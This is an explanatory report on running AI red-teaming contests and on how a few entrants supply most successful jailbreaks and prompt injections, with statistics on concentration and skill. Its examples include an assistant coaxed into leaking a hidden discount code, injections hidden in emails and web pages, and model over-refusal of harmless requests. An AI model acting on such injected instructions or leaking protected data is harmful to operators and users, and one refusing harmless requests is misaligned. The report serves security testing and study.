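# Designing red-teaming contests when a few attackers find most of the breaks

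## What a red-teaming contest is and what it can be for

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The term comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy, and computer security adopted it long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. Someone who red-teams an AI model mostly writes requests, documents or web pages that might lead the model to do something its developer or operator has forbidden. A red-teaming contest opens this work to outsiders and pays prizes for success.

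Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the best-documented series of such contests on an online platform called the Arena. Its first contest, in September and October 2024, had 631 entrants, about 100,000 attempts and $40,000 in prizes, according to the company. In the spring 2025 contest, almost 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The largest prize pool so far, $300,000, was for a contest that opened in October 2026, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

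Two kinds of attack recur in these contests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety restrictions would normally make it refuse. A prompt injection puts instructions in the text a model processes so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat (direct injection) or hide them in an email, file or web page that an AI agent, a model able to use tools and take actions, will read while working for someone else (indirect injection). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a success rate of 27.1% for indirect injections in the 2025 contest, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

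### One target from start to finish

Suppose a bakery's website has a chat assistant that takes orders. Its hidden instructions contain this week's staff discount code and a rule never to give the code to a customer. A contest organiser builds a simulated copy of the assistant on model A and posts a target, which is one pairing of a system with a forbidden behaviour, here "model A" and "reveals the staff discount code". Under the posted success criteria, the assistant's reply must contain the complete code, and a reply that only repeats the entrant's guess does not count.

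An entrant is chatting with model A, but she does not know which model it is because the organiser has given every model an alias. When the model refuses her first request, she tries another approach. On her ninth attempt, it reveals half the code. She submits this, but an automatic judge rejects it within seconds. On her fourteenth attempt, the model writes out the whole code with a space in the middle. The automatic judge rejects this too, because it checks for the exact string. She appeals, and a human judge reads the exchange and accepts it, so she is credited with one break on the leaderboard.

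Her earnings depend on the prize rules. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the rulebook of the 2025 contest, describes a $15,000 pool that the organiser divides equally among all breaks in the first two weeks. If there were 3,000 breaks, each would earn $5. The rulebook also sets a minimum payout of $100, so she would carry her $5 over to a later contest unless other prizes brought her total to $100. A second break of the same target would not raise her score on the main leaderboard.

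The 2025 contest used AI judges for instant verdicts and experts from the British and American government AI institutes for appeals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which most targets had two judges. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, and a language model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. For an attack to count, the reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have given a somewhat different count of breaks.

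### What the organiser counts

An attempt is one try at making one system show one forbidden behaviour, and a break is an attempt that the judges accept as successful. The attack success rate is breaks divided by attempts. In the bakery example it is 1 in 14, or 7%. But the entrant submitted only two attempts for judging, so an organiser who divided breaks by submissions would report 50%.

The same gap appears in published results. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks, so breaks made up 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The 2025 contest produced about 62,000 breaks, or 3.4% of its attempts, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall rate of 12.7% because it defines the rate over user sessions. Comparing contests therefore requires checking the denominators first.

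Coverage is the share of existing weaknesses that the contest has found. Nobody has a list of those weaknesses, so organisers usually report how many of the posted targets someone broke. Counting distinct methods is stricter, since one method may break twenty targets. Coverage and attack success rate can look very different for the same system. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, succeeded, but those breaks covered 13 of the 37 forbidden behaviours. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, covering all 37 behaviours.

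### Three formats

A timed leaderboard contest runs for days or weeks on a posted set of targets and ranks the entrants. The 2025 contest ran from 8 March to 6 April and released new targets in four weekly waves, which gave latecomers a chance. It ranked entrants by the number of different targets they had broken and settled ties by speed. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, the rules of a contest run by the mobile operators' trade association, settles ties first by the share of an entrant's submissions that succeeded, and only then by speed. The tie-break decided the order of the top five in 2025. In the final table that Gray Swan published, all five had 924 breaks, presumably because they had run out of targets. The fourth-ranked entrant won the most money of the five, about $9,260 compared with $7,330 for the first-ranked entrant, because the contest also awarded prizes on other criteria.

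An open bounty has no ranking and usually no closing date. Anyone may report a flaw, and the organiser pays for each report that meets a published standard. Software companies have paid for security research this way for decades, and AI developers now do the same. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reported a top reward of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. Participants report their successes, but the organiser seldom learns how many attempts failed, so a bounty gives no usable attack success rate.

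A private bounty admits only applicants vetted by the organiser. OpenAI (2026) runs one on biological risk and made it a standing programme in July 2026. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The main reward is for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a system's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. Secrecy makes sense here because publishing a successful jailbreak could do harm, but it also means far fewer people try.

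Organisers mix these formats. Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs both public arenas and private ones for AI developers. The private arenas use vetted entrants and sometimes models with their guardrails removed.

### Three aims

Organisers tend to speak of "testing robustness" as if that were one purpose. There are at least three, and they call for different contests.

One aim is to find at least one severe weakness. A single demonstration that an outsider can extract something dangerous may be enough to make a developer postpone a model's release. For this aim, the total number of breaks and the average entrant's performance hardly matter.

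Another purpose is to find as many different weaknesses as possible, so that the developer can repair them or build tests from them. Repeated examples of the same weakness add little and may do harm. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a larger set of attacks may hide many repeats of the same one.

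The remaining aim is to compare systems fairly, for a buyer or a regulator who wants to know which of several models resists attack best. This requires equal pressure on every model. Dziemian and colleagues partly achieved this by giving each entrant a different set of aliases for the models and listing the models in the order of those aliases, so that no model was at the top of everyone's list. Even so, the contest and a later test ranked the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate during the contest. When the organisers afterwards ran a fixed selection of 2,679 successful attacks against every model, the attacks succeeded more often against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%). Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attack best in both rankings.

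A small example shows how the aims differ. The bakery assistant now runs on three models, A, B and C, and the organiser posts the discount-code target for each. A fourth, severe target is to make model A reveal another customer's home address. Three entrants take part, and each cell shows breaks out of attempts.

| Entrant | A, discount code | B, discount code | C, discount code | A, home address |
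|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | none tried | none tried | none tried | 1 of 150 |
| Y | 60 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Z | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

If the organiser wants to find one severe weakness, X is the only entrant who matters, even though X found just one break and ranks last on a leaderboard that counts breaks. Only X showed that the bakery's assistant can leak addresses.

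Y matters most for coverage. Y broke three of the four targets, and without Y the contest would have covered only two. Fifty-nine of Y's 62 breaks add nothing to coverage because they were on targets Y had already broken.

To compare the models fairly, the organiser needs Z's results, because Z is the only attacker in the table who made the same number of attempts, 100, on each model. Pooling all attempts on the discount code makes model A look weakest, with an attack success rate of 30% (60 of 200), compared with 19% (21 of 110) for model B and about 1% (1 of 110) for model C. But all the successful attacks on A came from Y, who found something that worked there and kept using it, and who made only ten attempts each on B and C. Z succeeded only against B. Z's results come from one person, though, and they cannot show that A is safe, since Y broke it.

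### Why not simply use a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that evaluators give to every model in the same way, unlike a contest in which entrants choose their own targets. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, and governments continue to build them. For example, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that grades models on data reserved for the test.

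In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan (2025) said that a good benchmark score can give a false sense of security, because benchmarks fix the forbidden behaviours in advance and use attacks that do not respond to the defence. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero. Keeping the test items secret stops developers from training on them, but it does not make the items adapt to a new defence as an attacker would.

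Gray Swan sells red teaming, so one would expect it to say this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, doesn't sell it and reaches the same view, though it was a partner in the research by Dziemian and colleagues and receives data from the contest. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026), which accompanied that research, CAISI argues that security tests must keep changing because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and fit them to particular defences. Contestants do the same against real models. CAISI also wants the data to improve its own measurements. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the centre produced under its new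 name with the two US security agencies, advises developers to have both people and AI systems red-team their control measures before deployment. A contest is only one way to do this.

In practice, contests and benchmarks supply material for each other. The organisers of the 2025 contest turned its results into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, so a weakness that no entrant found will be missing from the benchmark too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 17 benchmarks alongside 19 public contests that supply attacks for its testing.

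### The result depends on who turned up

Success in these contests is very uneven. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled entrants disproportionately influenced their results. They also identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked across at least three scenarios each, and four of the five each came from a single entrant. If those four people had not taken part, the organisers might have reported more robust models and fewer shared weaknesses, even though the models were the same. Organisers can't easily identify such people in advance. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer. He also said that the pool of people able and willing to attack the newest systems has since shrunk. A contest may therefore produce few breaks because the systems are robust, or because the person who could have broken them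 did not enter.

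## Measuring how concentrated the breaks are

After a contest, the organiser can use the number of breaks each person found to measure how much the result depends on a few entrants. Most of the available measures come from the study of incomes. They can give quite different impressions of the same contest, so it helps to know what each one is sensitive to before looking at real data.

### The measures in a small example

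Suppose ten people enter a contest and find 100 breaks between them: 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

A top share is the fraction of all breaks that the most productive entrants found. Here the top 10% is one person, who found 50% of the breaks, and the top 20% found 70%. Calculating a top share requires only the top of the ranking and the total number of breaks, which are often all that an organiser publishes. But a single top share doesn't show how breaks are distributed within the top group or among the remaining entrants.

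The Lorenz curve covers every cut-off. With entrants ordered from fewest breaks to most, it plots the fraction of all breaks found by each fraction of entrants, counting from the bottom. In the example, the bottom half found 10% of the breaks, the bottom 80% found 30% and the bottom 90% found 50%. If everyone had found the same number of breaks, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The more unevenly the breaks are distributed, the further the curve falls below that line.

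The Gini coefficient measures how far the curve sags below the diagonal. It is the area between the two, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It equals 0 when everyone has the same total and approaches 1 when one person out of many has everything. In the example it is 0.63.

The effective number of contributors is the number of equally productive people who would give the same concentration. It equals one divided by the sum of the squares of each person's share of the breaks. In the example, the squares are 0.25 for the first person, 0.04 for the second, 0.01 for the third and so on, and they sum to 0.308. One divided by 0.308 is about 3.2, so the contest is as concentrated as one in which roughly three people found equal shares of the breaks. If all ten people had found ten breaks each, the effective number would be ten.

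Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest shares, and entrants with no breaks don't change the effective number at all. This is useful because it is often unclear who counts as an entrant, since many people register, look around and leave. If ten such people with no breaks join the example, the top 10% becomes two people and its share rises from 50% to 70%. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.63 to 0.815, while the effective number stays at 3.2. Anyone who quotes a Gini coefficient or the share of a top percentage should therefore say whether the count includes everyone who registered, everyone who made an attempt or only those who found a break.

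### The tail exponent

All these measures describe the people who took part. The tail exponent, g, is a parameter in a model of how their totals arose, and that model may also apply to people who have not entered yet. Under a power law, the fraction of people who find more than x breaks is proportional to x^(−g). If g = 1, half as many people find more than 200 breaks as find more than 100, and if g = 2, a quarter as many do.

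The exponent fixes every top share. Under an exact power law, a person who stands at the edge of the top fraction u has a total proportional to u^(−1/g). Adding up everyone's totals from the very top (u = 0) down to u = p gives a sum proportional to p^(1−1/g). For the whole population p is 1, and the sum is the same constant times 1. Dividing one by the other leaves the share of the top fraction p:

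share = p^(1−1/g)

| Tail exponent g | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 68% | 46% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% |

The formula holds only for g above 1, because at 1 or below the population has no finite average. Solving it for g gives g = 1 / (1 − ln S / ln p), where S is the share held by the top fraction p. The rule that 20% of people do 80% of the work corresponds to g of about 1.16.

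### The 2025 contest by total breaks

Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* lists the top 100 entrants of the 2025 contest in two tables, one frozen when the last wave closed and one that still updates as people keep playing. One entrant is 63rd in the frozen table with 369 breaks and 14th in the live one with 659, so the choice of table matters. The figures below come from the frozen table. The total of 62,137 breaks is the sum of the counts Gray Swan reported for each of the 22 models at the close. The percentages of entrants assume a field of 2,000, slightly more than took part.

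| Group | Share of entrants | Breaks | Share of breaks | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.5% | 8,955 | 14.4% | 1.58 |
| Top 50 | 2.5% | 31,411 | 50.6% | 1.23 |
| Top 100 | 5% | 45,772 | 73.7% | 1.11 |

One entrant in forty supplied half of the breaks. The shares in the table are accurate only if Gray Swan counted breaks the same way for people and for models. The ranking of people leaves out repeat breaks, so if the totals by model include them, the true shares are higher.

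The other 1,900 or so entrants had 16,365 breaks between them, fewer than nine each on average. Their individual totals are not public, but none of them can have had more than 163, the total of the person in 100th place. At one extreme, all 1,900 had the same small number. At the other, about 100 of them had 163 each and the rest had none. The Gini coefficient would be about 0.70 in the first case and 0.93 in the second, and the share of the top 10% could be anywhere between 75% and nearly 100%. But the effective number of contributors would be 151 in the first case and 138 in the second. It is by far the best of these measures for someone who has only a leaderboard and a total, because it depends on the sum of the squared shares, which the small unknown shares hardly affect.

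In this sense a field of almost 2,000 people was worth about 140 to 150 equal contributors.

### What the score cap hides

The top five tied at 924 breaks, which is 44 behaviours times 21 models, so 924 looks like the highest possible score. The contest had 22 models, two of which joined late, and presumably one of them did not count towards this ranking. People kept playing after the close, but nobody has passed 924 on the live table, which supports this reading. The weekly tables show a similar pattern, with two people tied for first place at 180 breaks in the first wave, four at 180 in the second, and five at 220 in the third.

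The cap comes from Gray Swan's rule that repeat breaks of a target earn no points. The rule sensibly stops people from climbing the leaderboard by repeating one trick, but it also limits how much inequality the table can show. Of the 62,137 total breaks, ten people could have held at most 9,240, or 14.9%. The actual top ten held 14.4%. Their share is therefore almost entirely a product of the rules, and isn't evidence that the best attackers were only a little better than the rest. The cap also kept the effective number from falling below 67, however unequal the entrants were.

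The cap narrows the gaps between ranks well beyond the five people who reached it. Everyone in the top ten had at least 90% of the maximum. The person in first place had only 1.9 times as many breaks as the person in 50th. A power law with g = 1.23, the exponent implied by the top 50's share, would give a ratio of about 24.

The table also doesn't show how far apart the top five people are, because the tie-break by speed only ranks them. One may have needed an hour a day and another every evening for a month. If the contest had posted another 500 targets, one might have broken them all while another got stuck.

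Each of these five people broke every target that counted, so any one of them alone would have given the organiser full coverage of the posted list. The first-ranked entrant supplied 1.5% of the breaks but 100% of that coverage. The organiser could still have lost that person and kept full coverage, because the other four had broken the same targets. A high share of breaks is a reason for concern only if nobody else could have found them.

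### Counting who got there first

The contest also had 86 speed prizes, each for the first person to break every behaviour of one wave on one model. Nobody came close to winning them all, so no score cap affected the results. The contest looks far more concentrated when measured by these prizes. Only 20 people won any, ten of them won 75 of the 86 (87%), and the effective number of winners was 11.6.

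Seven of the ten biggest winners were also in the top ten by total breaks, but the other three ranked 60th, 73rd and 90th and won 18 prizes between them. Two people who each won one prize were not in the top 100 by total breaks. The entrants who ranked seventh and ninth by total breaks won no prizes. An organiser who invited the top ten by total breaks to a private follow-up would have missed three of the fastest attackers.

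Being first is an imperfect measure of ability, though. Someone who finished a minute after the winner got nothing, and so did someone who broke eight of nine behaviours before anyone else but never broke the ninth. Each wave opened on a Saturday at 1 p.m. Eastern time, and winners had claimed 41 of the 86 prizes within twelve hours of an opening. People who worked that day, or lived where it was already night, were at a disadvantage. Counting total breaks instead favours people who stayed to the end. One entrant came 11th in the first wave with 168 breaks but finished 95th overall with 174, apparently having almost stopped after the first week.

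A third ranking in the same contest, which rewarded the 20 people who found the most over-refusals (harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses), produced another different group. Half of Gray Swan's 20 winners in this ranking were outside the top 100 by total breaks, and only two were in the top ten. Finding over-refusals is a different task from breaking a model, so an organiser who wants both cannot assume that the same people will supply them.

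An organiser should decide what to count, based on the aim of the contest, before asking who the top attackers are. Total breaks suit an organiser who wants many examples, while first breaks come closer to showing who can get through a new defence quickly.

### The indirect prompt injection contest

The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe had 464 entrants, and the top 50 accounted for about 88% of the attempts, submissions and breaks. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so one person could contribute many breaks of the same target as long as the wording differed. The cap that flattened the 2025 leaderboard ranking does not apply to these data.

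We can't tell from the published figures which contest was more unequal. The top 50 attackers held 88% of the breaks in the later contest and 51% in 2025, but they made up 11% of the field in the later contest and only 2.5% in 2025. A fair comparison would use the top 11% in 2025, whose share could have been anywhere from about 75% to 100%.

These figures put a ceiling on the effective number of contributors. Suppose activity was spread evenly within the top group of 50 people and evenly among the other 414. Each person in the top group would then hold 1.76% of the activity and each of the others about 0.03%. The squares of these 464 shares add up to 0.0155, which gives an effective number of 64. Any inequality within the groups would raise the sum and lower the effective number, so the contest's 464 entrants were equivalent to at most 64 equally active people, and quite possibly far fewer.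 If five of the 50 held half of the group's share, for example, the effective number would be 23.

The 88% also implies a tail exponent of about 1.06, close to the point where the formula stops working. Dziemian and colleagues call the distribution "Pareto", another name for a power law, based on a chart of cumulative shares. Many other distributions would produce a similar chart.

Even in this contest, counting breaks can understate how much one person mattered. The largest family of near-identical attacks, all from one entrant, accounted for 63 of the 8,648 breaks, or less than 1%, but it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

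### Other contests

Attacks can also be concentrated among a few people when there is no prize money. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, whether or not their attacks worked, and could do as many sets as they liked. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks, which gives an effective number of at most 77 by the same calculation as before. These are attempts rather than breaks, so the skew shows only that some workers chose to do much more than others.

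A score cap probably distorts an earlier Gray Swan contest as well. On Gray Swan's *Harmful AI Assistant Leaderboard*, four people are tied at 170 breaks across five models, which would be 34 per model. The 15 people in 6th to 20th place all have between 134 and 145, close to the 136 they would have from breaking everything on four models and little on the fifth. One model was in fact much harder to break, with 334 breaks in total against more than 1,100 for each of the others. The top 20 hold 47% of the 6,253 breaks. The leaderboard does not list the number of entrants, so neither a tail exponent nor a Gini coefficient can be calculated, but the effective number must lie between about 45 and 90. The fastest person to break all five models was not among the top 20 by breaks.

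The *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, gives some figures for individual participants. IMDA invited more than 80 people from 14 countries, trained them and gave them three hours to extract hidden text from simulated AI applications. They faced seven challenges in English and the same seven in a regional language. Every participant solved at least one challenge in each language, and only six solved all 14.

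This format could hardly produce a heavy tail. Everyone's total was between 2 and 14, so with 80 participants the effective number must be at least 35, or 44% of the field, compared with 7% or 8% in the 2025 contest. Selection and training may have made the participants more alike, but the short time and small number of tasks would have limited the differences anyway. Six people reached the maximum, so their scores do not show how much better they could have done.

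| Contest | What counts | Top group | Its share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 agent contest | Breaks, once per target and person | 50 of about 2,000 | 51% | 138 to 151 |
| 2025 agent contest | Prizes for breaking a whole wave first | 10 of 20 winners | 87% | 11.6 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Breaks without exact duplicates | 50 of 464 | 88% | at most 64 |
| Crowdworkers, 2022 | Attempts | 50 of 324 | 80% | at most 77 |
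| Harmful AI assistant | Breaks on the leaderboard | 20, field unknown | 47% | 45 to 90 |

### Be careful with power laws

An organiser with a complete list of totals can calculate the top shares, the Gini coefficient and the effective number directly. They need the tail exponent only to predict something outside the data, such as how good the best of 5,000 entrants would be, based on a contest with 500. Researchers have estimated exponents for bug bounties with such predictions in mind, but the published contest data are a poor basis for them.

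The totals on the 2025 leaderboard don't follow a single power law. If they did, the shares of the top 10, 50 and 100 would all imply the same exponent, but they imply 1.58, 1.23 and 1.11. The cap explains at least part of the disagreement, because it limits the largest totals and so makes the tail look thinner closer to the top. It would be unwise to extrapolate from either the top-10 or the top-100 share, since the first implies modest gains from recruiting more people and the second implies that a few newcomers could far outscore everyone so far.

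The formula can mislead in small groups because it describes an infinitely large population. When g is close to 1, much of the total belongs to people so rare that a group of a few hundred is unlikely to include one. If 464 people had exactly the totals that a power law predicts for each rank, using the exponent of 1.06 from the indirect prompt injection contest, the top 50 would hold about 63%, not the 88% used to derive that exponent. Reproducing 88% in a group of that size would require an exponent of about 0.7, which makes the population average infinite. An exponent derived from one top share is therefore at best a rough description of the skew.

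Truncated rankings are another problem. A leaderboard usually stops at the top 20 or 100, and a list of prizewinners may stop where the money ran out. A line fitted to the visible part is weak evidence about the people below it, and in a capped contest the cap distorts the visible part most. Over a short range, other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal (in which the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve), can look much like a power law but give very different predictions for the next record.

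When success rates are low, chance alone can make breaks look concentrated. The survey *SoK* (2026) found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public prompt-injection contests, LLMail-Inject and SaTML CTF, achieved their objective. If 100 equally able people each make 50 attempts with a 2% chance of success, each can expect one break, but about 37 will find none and the luckiest ten will find about 30% of the total. The effective number will be about 50 instead of 100. With an average of ten breaks per person, it would be about 91. An organiser should compare the measured concentration with what chance alone would produce before concluding that some attackers are more skilled than others.

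Most of these problems would disappear if organisers also published a table showing how many people had each number of breaks, including zero. The table wouldn't need to name anyone. A second column could count every distinct successful attack, including those the once-per-target rule leaves out.

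## Telling skill apart from hours, luck and choice of target

The people who find the most breaks may be better at attacking models, but they may also have spent more time, had more luck or chosen easier targets. Even a complete list of everyone's breaks would not show why they found so many more than others. These causes usually act together, and each requires a different change to the next contest.

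| Cause of the lead | What the organiser would see | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Leaders succeed more often on the same targets, including new ones | Find these people and bring them back |
| Time | Leaders make more attempts but succeed about as often per attempt | Get more hours of work, from almost anyone |
| Luck | New targets bring new leaders, and successful attacks often fail when repeated | Collect more attempts, and don't select people on one result |
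| Easier targets | The lead disappears when everyone attacks the same targets | Assign some targets, or give more credit for hard ones |

### Equal shares of attempts and breaks

In the indirect prompt injection contest, the top 50 entrants accounted for about 88% of the breaks and about 88% of the attempts. If the same 50 people account for both figures, they averaged about 4,780 attempts and 152 breaks each, while the other 414 entrants averaged 79 attempts and 2.5 breaks. On these figures, both groups succeeded on 3.2% of attempts, so the leaders found more breaks only because they tried more often.

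The contest leaders' 4,780 attempts come to about 340 a day over the two weeks of waves that counted. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a test of a defence against prompt injection, seven professional red teamers produced 2,894 attacks in 144 hours, or 20 an hour. At that pace, 340 attempts would take 17 hours, so the contest leaders presumably sent the same text to many models or used software.

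The equal shares don't show whether the leaders were more skilled, because the 50 people with the most breaks may not be the 50 with the most attempts. The 50 with the most breaks found 88% of the breaks, and no group of 50 made more than 88% of the attempts, so their success rate was at least average. If they made only 70% of the attempts, their rate was 4.0%, compared with 1.3% for everyone else.

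Skilled people may also choose harder targets, which lowers their overall success rate. Suppose a beginner succeeds on 0.5% of attempts against the hardest model and 8.5% against the easiest (the lowest and highest rates in that contest), and an expert succeeds twice as often on each. The expert makes 900 attempts on the hardest model and 100 on the easiest, and finds 26 breaks. The beginner does the reverse and finds about 77. The expert's overall success rate is about a third of the beginner's, even though it is twice as high on each model.

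People sometimes concentrate on the hardest target. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of attempts on Crucible, a free site with 30 challenges involving language models. The hardest challenge attracted 55,201 of the 214,271 attempts, more than a quarter, but only 0.03% of them succeeded, compared with 28% on the easiest. Anyone who worked mainly on the hardest challenge would look unskilled in a table of success rates. In the indirect prompt injection contest, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, but those counts don't show how each person divided their time among the models.

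Staying longer in a contest can also hide an attacker's skill. A good attacker breaks the easy targets early and spends the remaining days on hard ones, which lowers their average success rate. Early success also gives people a reason to stay, so a large number of attempts can be partly a result of skill. A beginner who gives up after ten failures adds only those ten to the data, even if they would have failed many more times had they continued.

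Reusing a method also makes success rates harder to interpret. Someone may fail 500 times, find something that works and then succeed on one target after another. Their overall success rate combines the long search with the easy successes that followed. Dziemian and colleagues found that breaks generally rose in proportion to attempts, but rose faster on several models somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. They suggest that entrants may have found an effective strategy at that point and reused it.

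### Time, effort and software

Persistence clearly helps. On Crucible, only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. Even so, more time can look like it goes with less success. Mulla and colleagues found that users spent a median of 22 minutes on challenges they solved and 42 minutes on challenges they did not. Users spent longer on the unsolved challenges because they kept trying when they were stuck, whereas they could stop once they had solved one.

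The kind of effort may matter as much as the amount. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) tested a tool that rewrites attacks from the viewpoint of an invented persona. Participants who did more further editing of the rewritten prompts had more success (a correlation of 0.79), while those who created more personas had less (−0.68). The study had only 11 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is 0.35 to 0.94.

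An organiser can remove differences in hours by giving everyone the same time. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people had 45 minutes each, though one stopped ten minutes early. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded. But attempts took from 1 to 26 exchanges with the model, so equal time did not mean equal numbers of attempts. People also averaged only about four attempts each, which gave little basis for ranking them.

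Attackers can automate their attempts, so organizers who record only the number of attempts can't tell whether a user ran a script or spent many hours working by hand. In Mulla and colleagues' data, the most active user made 37,698 attempts, while the median user made 18. They estimate that users solved 70% of the challenges on which they used some automation, compared with 48% of those they attacked by hand. Users automated only about 5% of the time, and they were more likely to do so on hard challenges. Mulla and colleagues also classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the comparison partly measures persistence.

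### Luck and the weekly rankings

A language model doesn't always give the same reply to the same text, so two people can send the same attack and get different results. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Even for the more robust Claude and GPT models, they report only that at least half worked again.

Over hundreds of attempts, this kind of luck mostly evens out. Entrants in the 2025 contest averaged about 900 attempts and 31 breaks each. If everyone had made 900 attempts with the same chance of success, the luckiest of 2,000 people would have had about 50 breaks. The entrant in 100th place had 163, and the leaders had 924.

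The weekly rankings support the same conclusion. Eight of Gray Swan's top ten in week one were also in the top ten in week three, and the other two came 12th and 19th. The eight had to break week three's new targets to stay in the top ten.

Chance alone can't explain an overlap of eight or more people between two weeks' top tens. If each top ten were a random draw from 2,000 people, the expected overlap would be 10 × 10 / 2,000, or 0.05 people. That baseline is too low, because most entrants did very little. If only 100 people were ever in contention, the expected overlap would be one person, and the probability of eight or more would be about 1 in 100 million. With only 40 contenders, the expected overlap would be 2.5 people and the probability about 1 in 43,000.

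Other things besides skill also last from week to week. Someone with a lot of free time in the first week of March may well have it in the third. A script keeps working, and so does a lucky discovery. Almost all the models stayed the same throughout the contest, so someone who stumbled on a method in week one could use it again in week three. The weekly prizes also gave early winners a reason to return.

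The people who stayed at the top had both the ability and the time. A strong entrant who largely stopped playing dropped down the table, like the one who came 11th in the first wave and 95th overall. To separate ability from time, an organiser would need each person's weekly attempts and hours, which the leaderboard doesn't list.

### Studies of experts and novices

The best-known direct comparison of novices and experts is now mainly of historical interest. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who chose 1 to 5 counted as novices and the 46 who chose 6 to 10 as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their attacks, which made four groups of 23. Everyone had the same task, getting GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story, and could make as many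 attempts as they liked and stop at any time.

Annotators scored each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 3. Experts reached a best score of 2 or 3 more often than novices did, and some novices never got past a refusal. Experts also had higher total scores. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to the best score (p = 0.12).

People could stop whenever they liked, so experts may have scored higher partly because they kept trying, and more attempts raise both the best score and the total. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the self-ratings may be biased and that few participants rated themselves 8 or higher. A difference between two broad groups is weak evidence about the few exceptional attackers who dominate a contest, and those attackers have little room to stand out on one easy task with an old model.

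The study suggests that expertise at the time was partly familiarity with jailbreaks already in circulation, which most experts imitated. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices, compared with 11 experts, began by simply asking for the story, which never worked. The novices' own attacks were more varied, so experience may not always be an advantage when an organiser wants many different methods.

Newer evidence suggests that knowing what to try can greatly raise an attacker's success rate. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous subject areas. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 expert-guided combinations qualified (77%), compared with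 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6%). On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 231 of 500 (46%) and 18 of 1,000 (2%).

Both methods used the same building blocks and attacked the same models, so easier targets can't explain the gap. With this many combinations, luck can't either. But random selection is a weaker baseline than a novice, who would avoid combinations that make no sense. The attacks also couldn't adapt to a model's replies, so the test leaves out a skill that contestants use constantly.

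Neither the experts nor random search found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On the two weaker models, the experts succeeded most in the same subject areas as random search (a rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding different ones.

*What Victims Take Away* (2026) cites some evidence from conventional hacking, a laboratory task in which people with more experience worked more efficiently. None of these studies gives experts and novices equal time on the same current models, which is the comparison an organiser would most want.

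### A model of skill and difficulty

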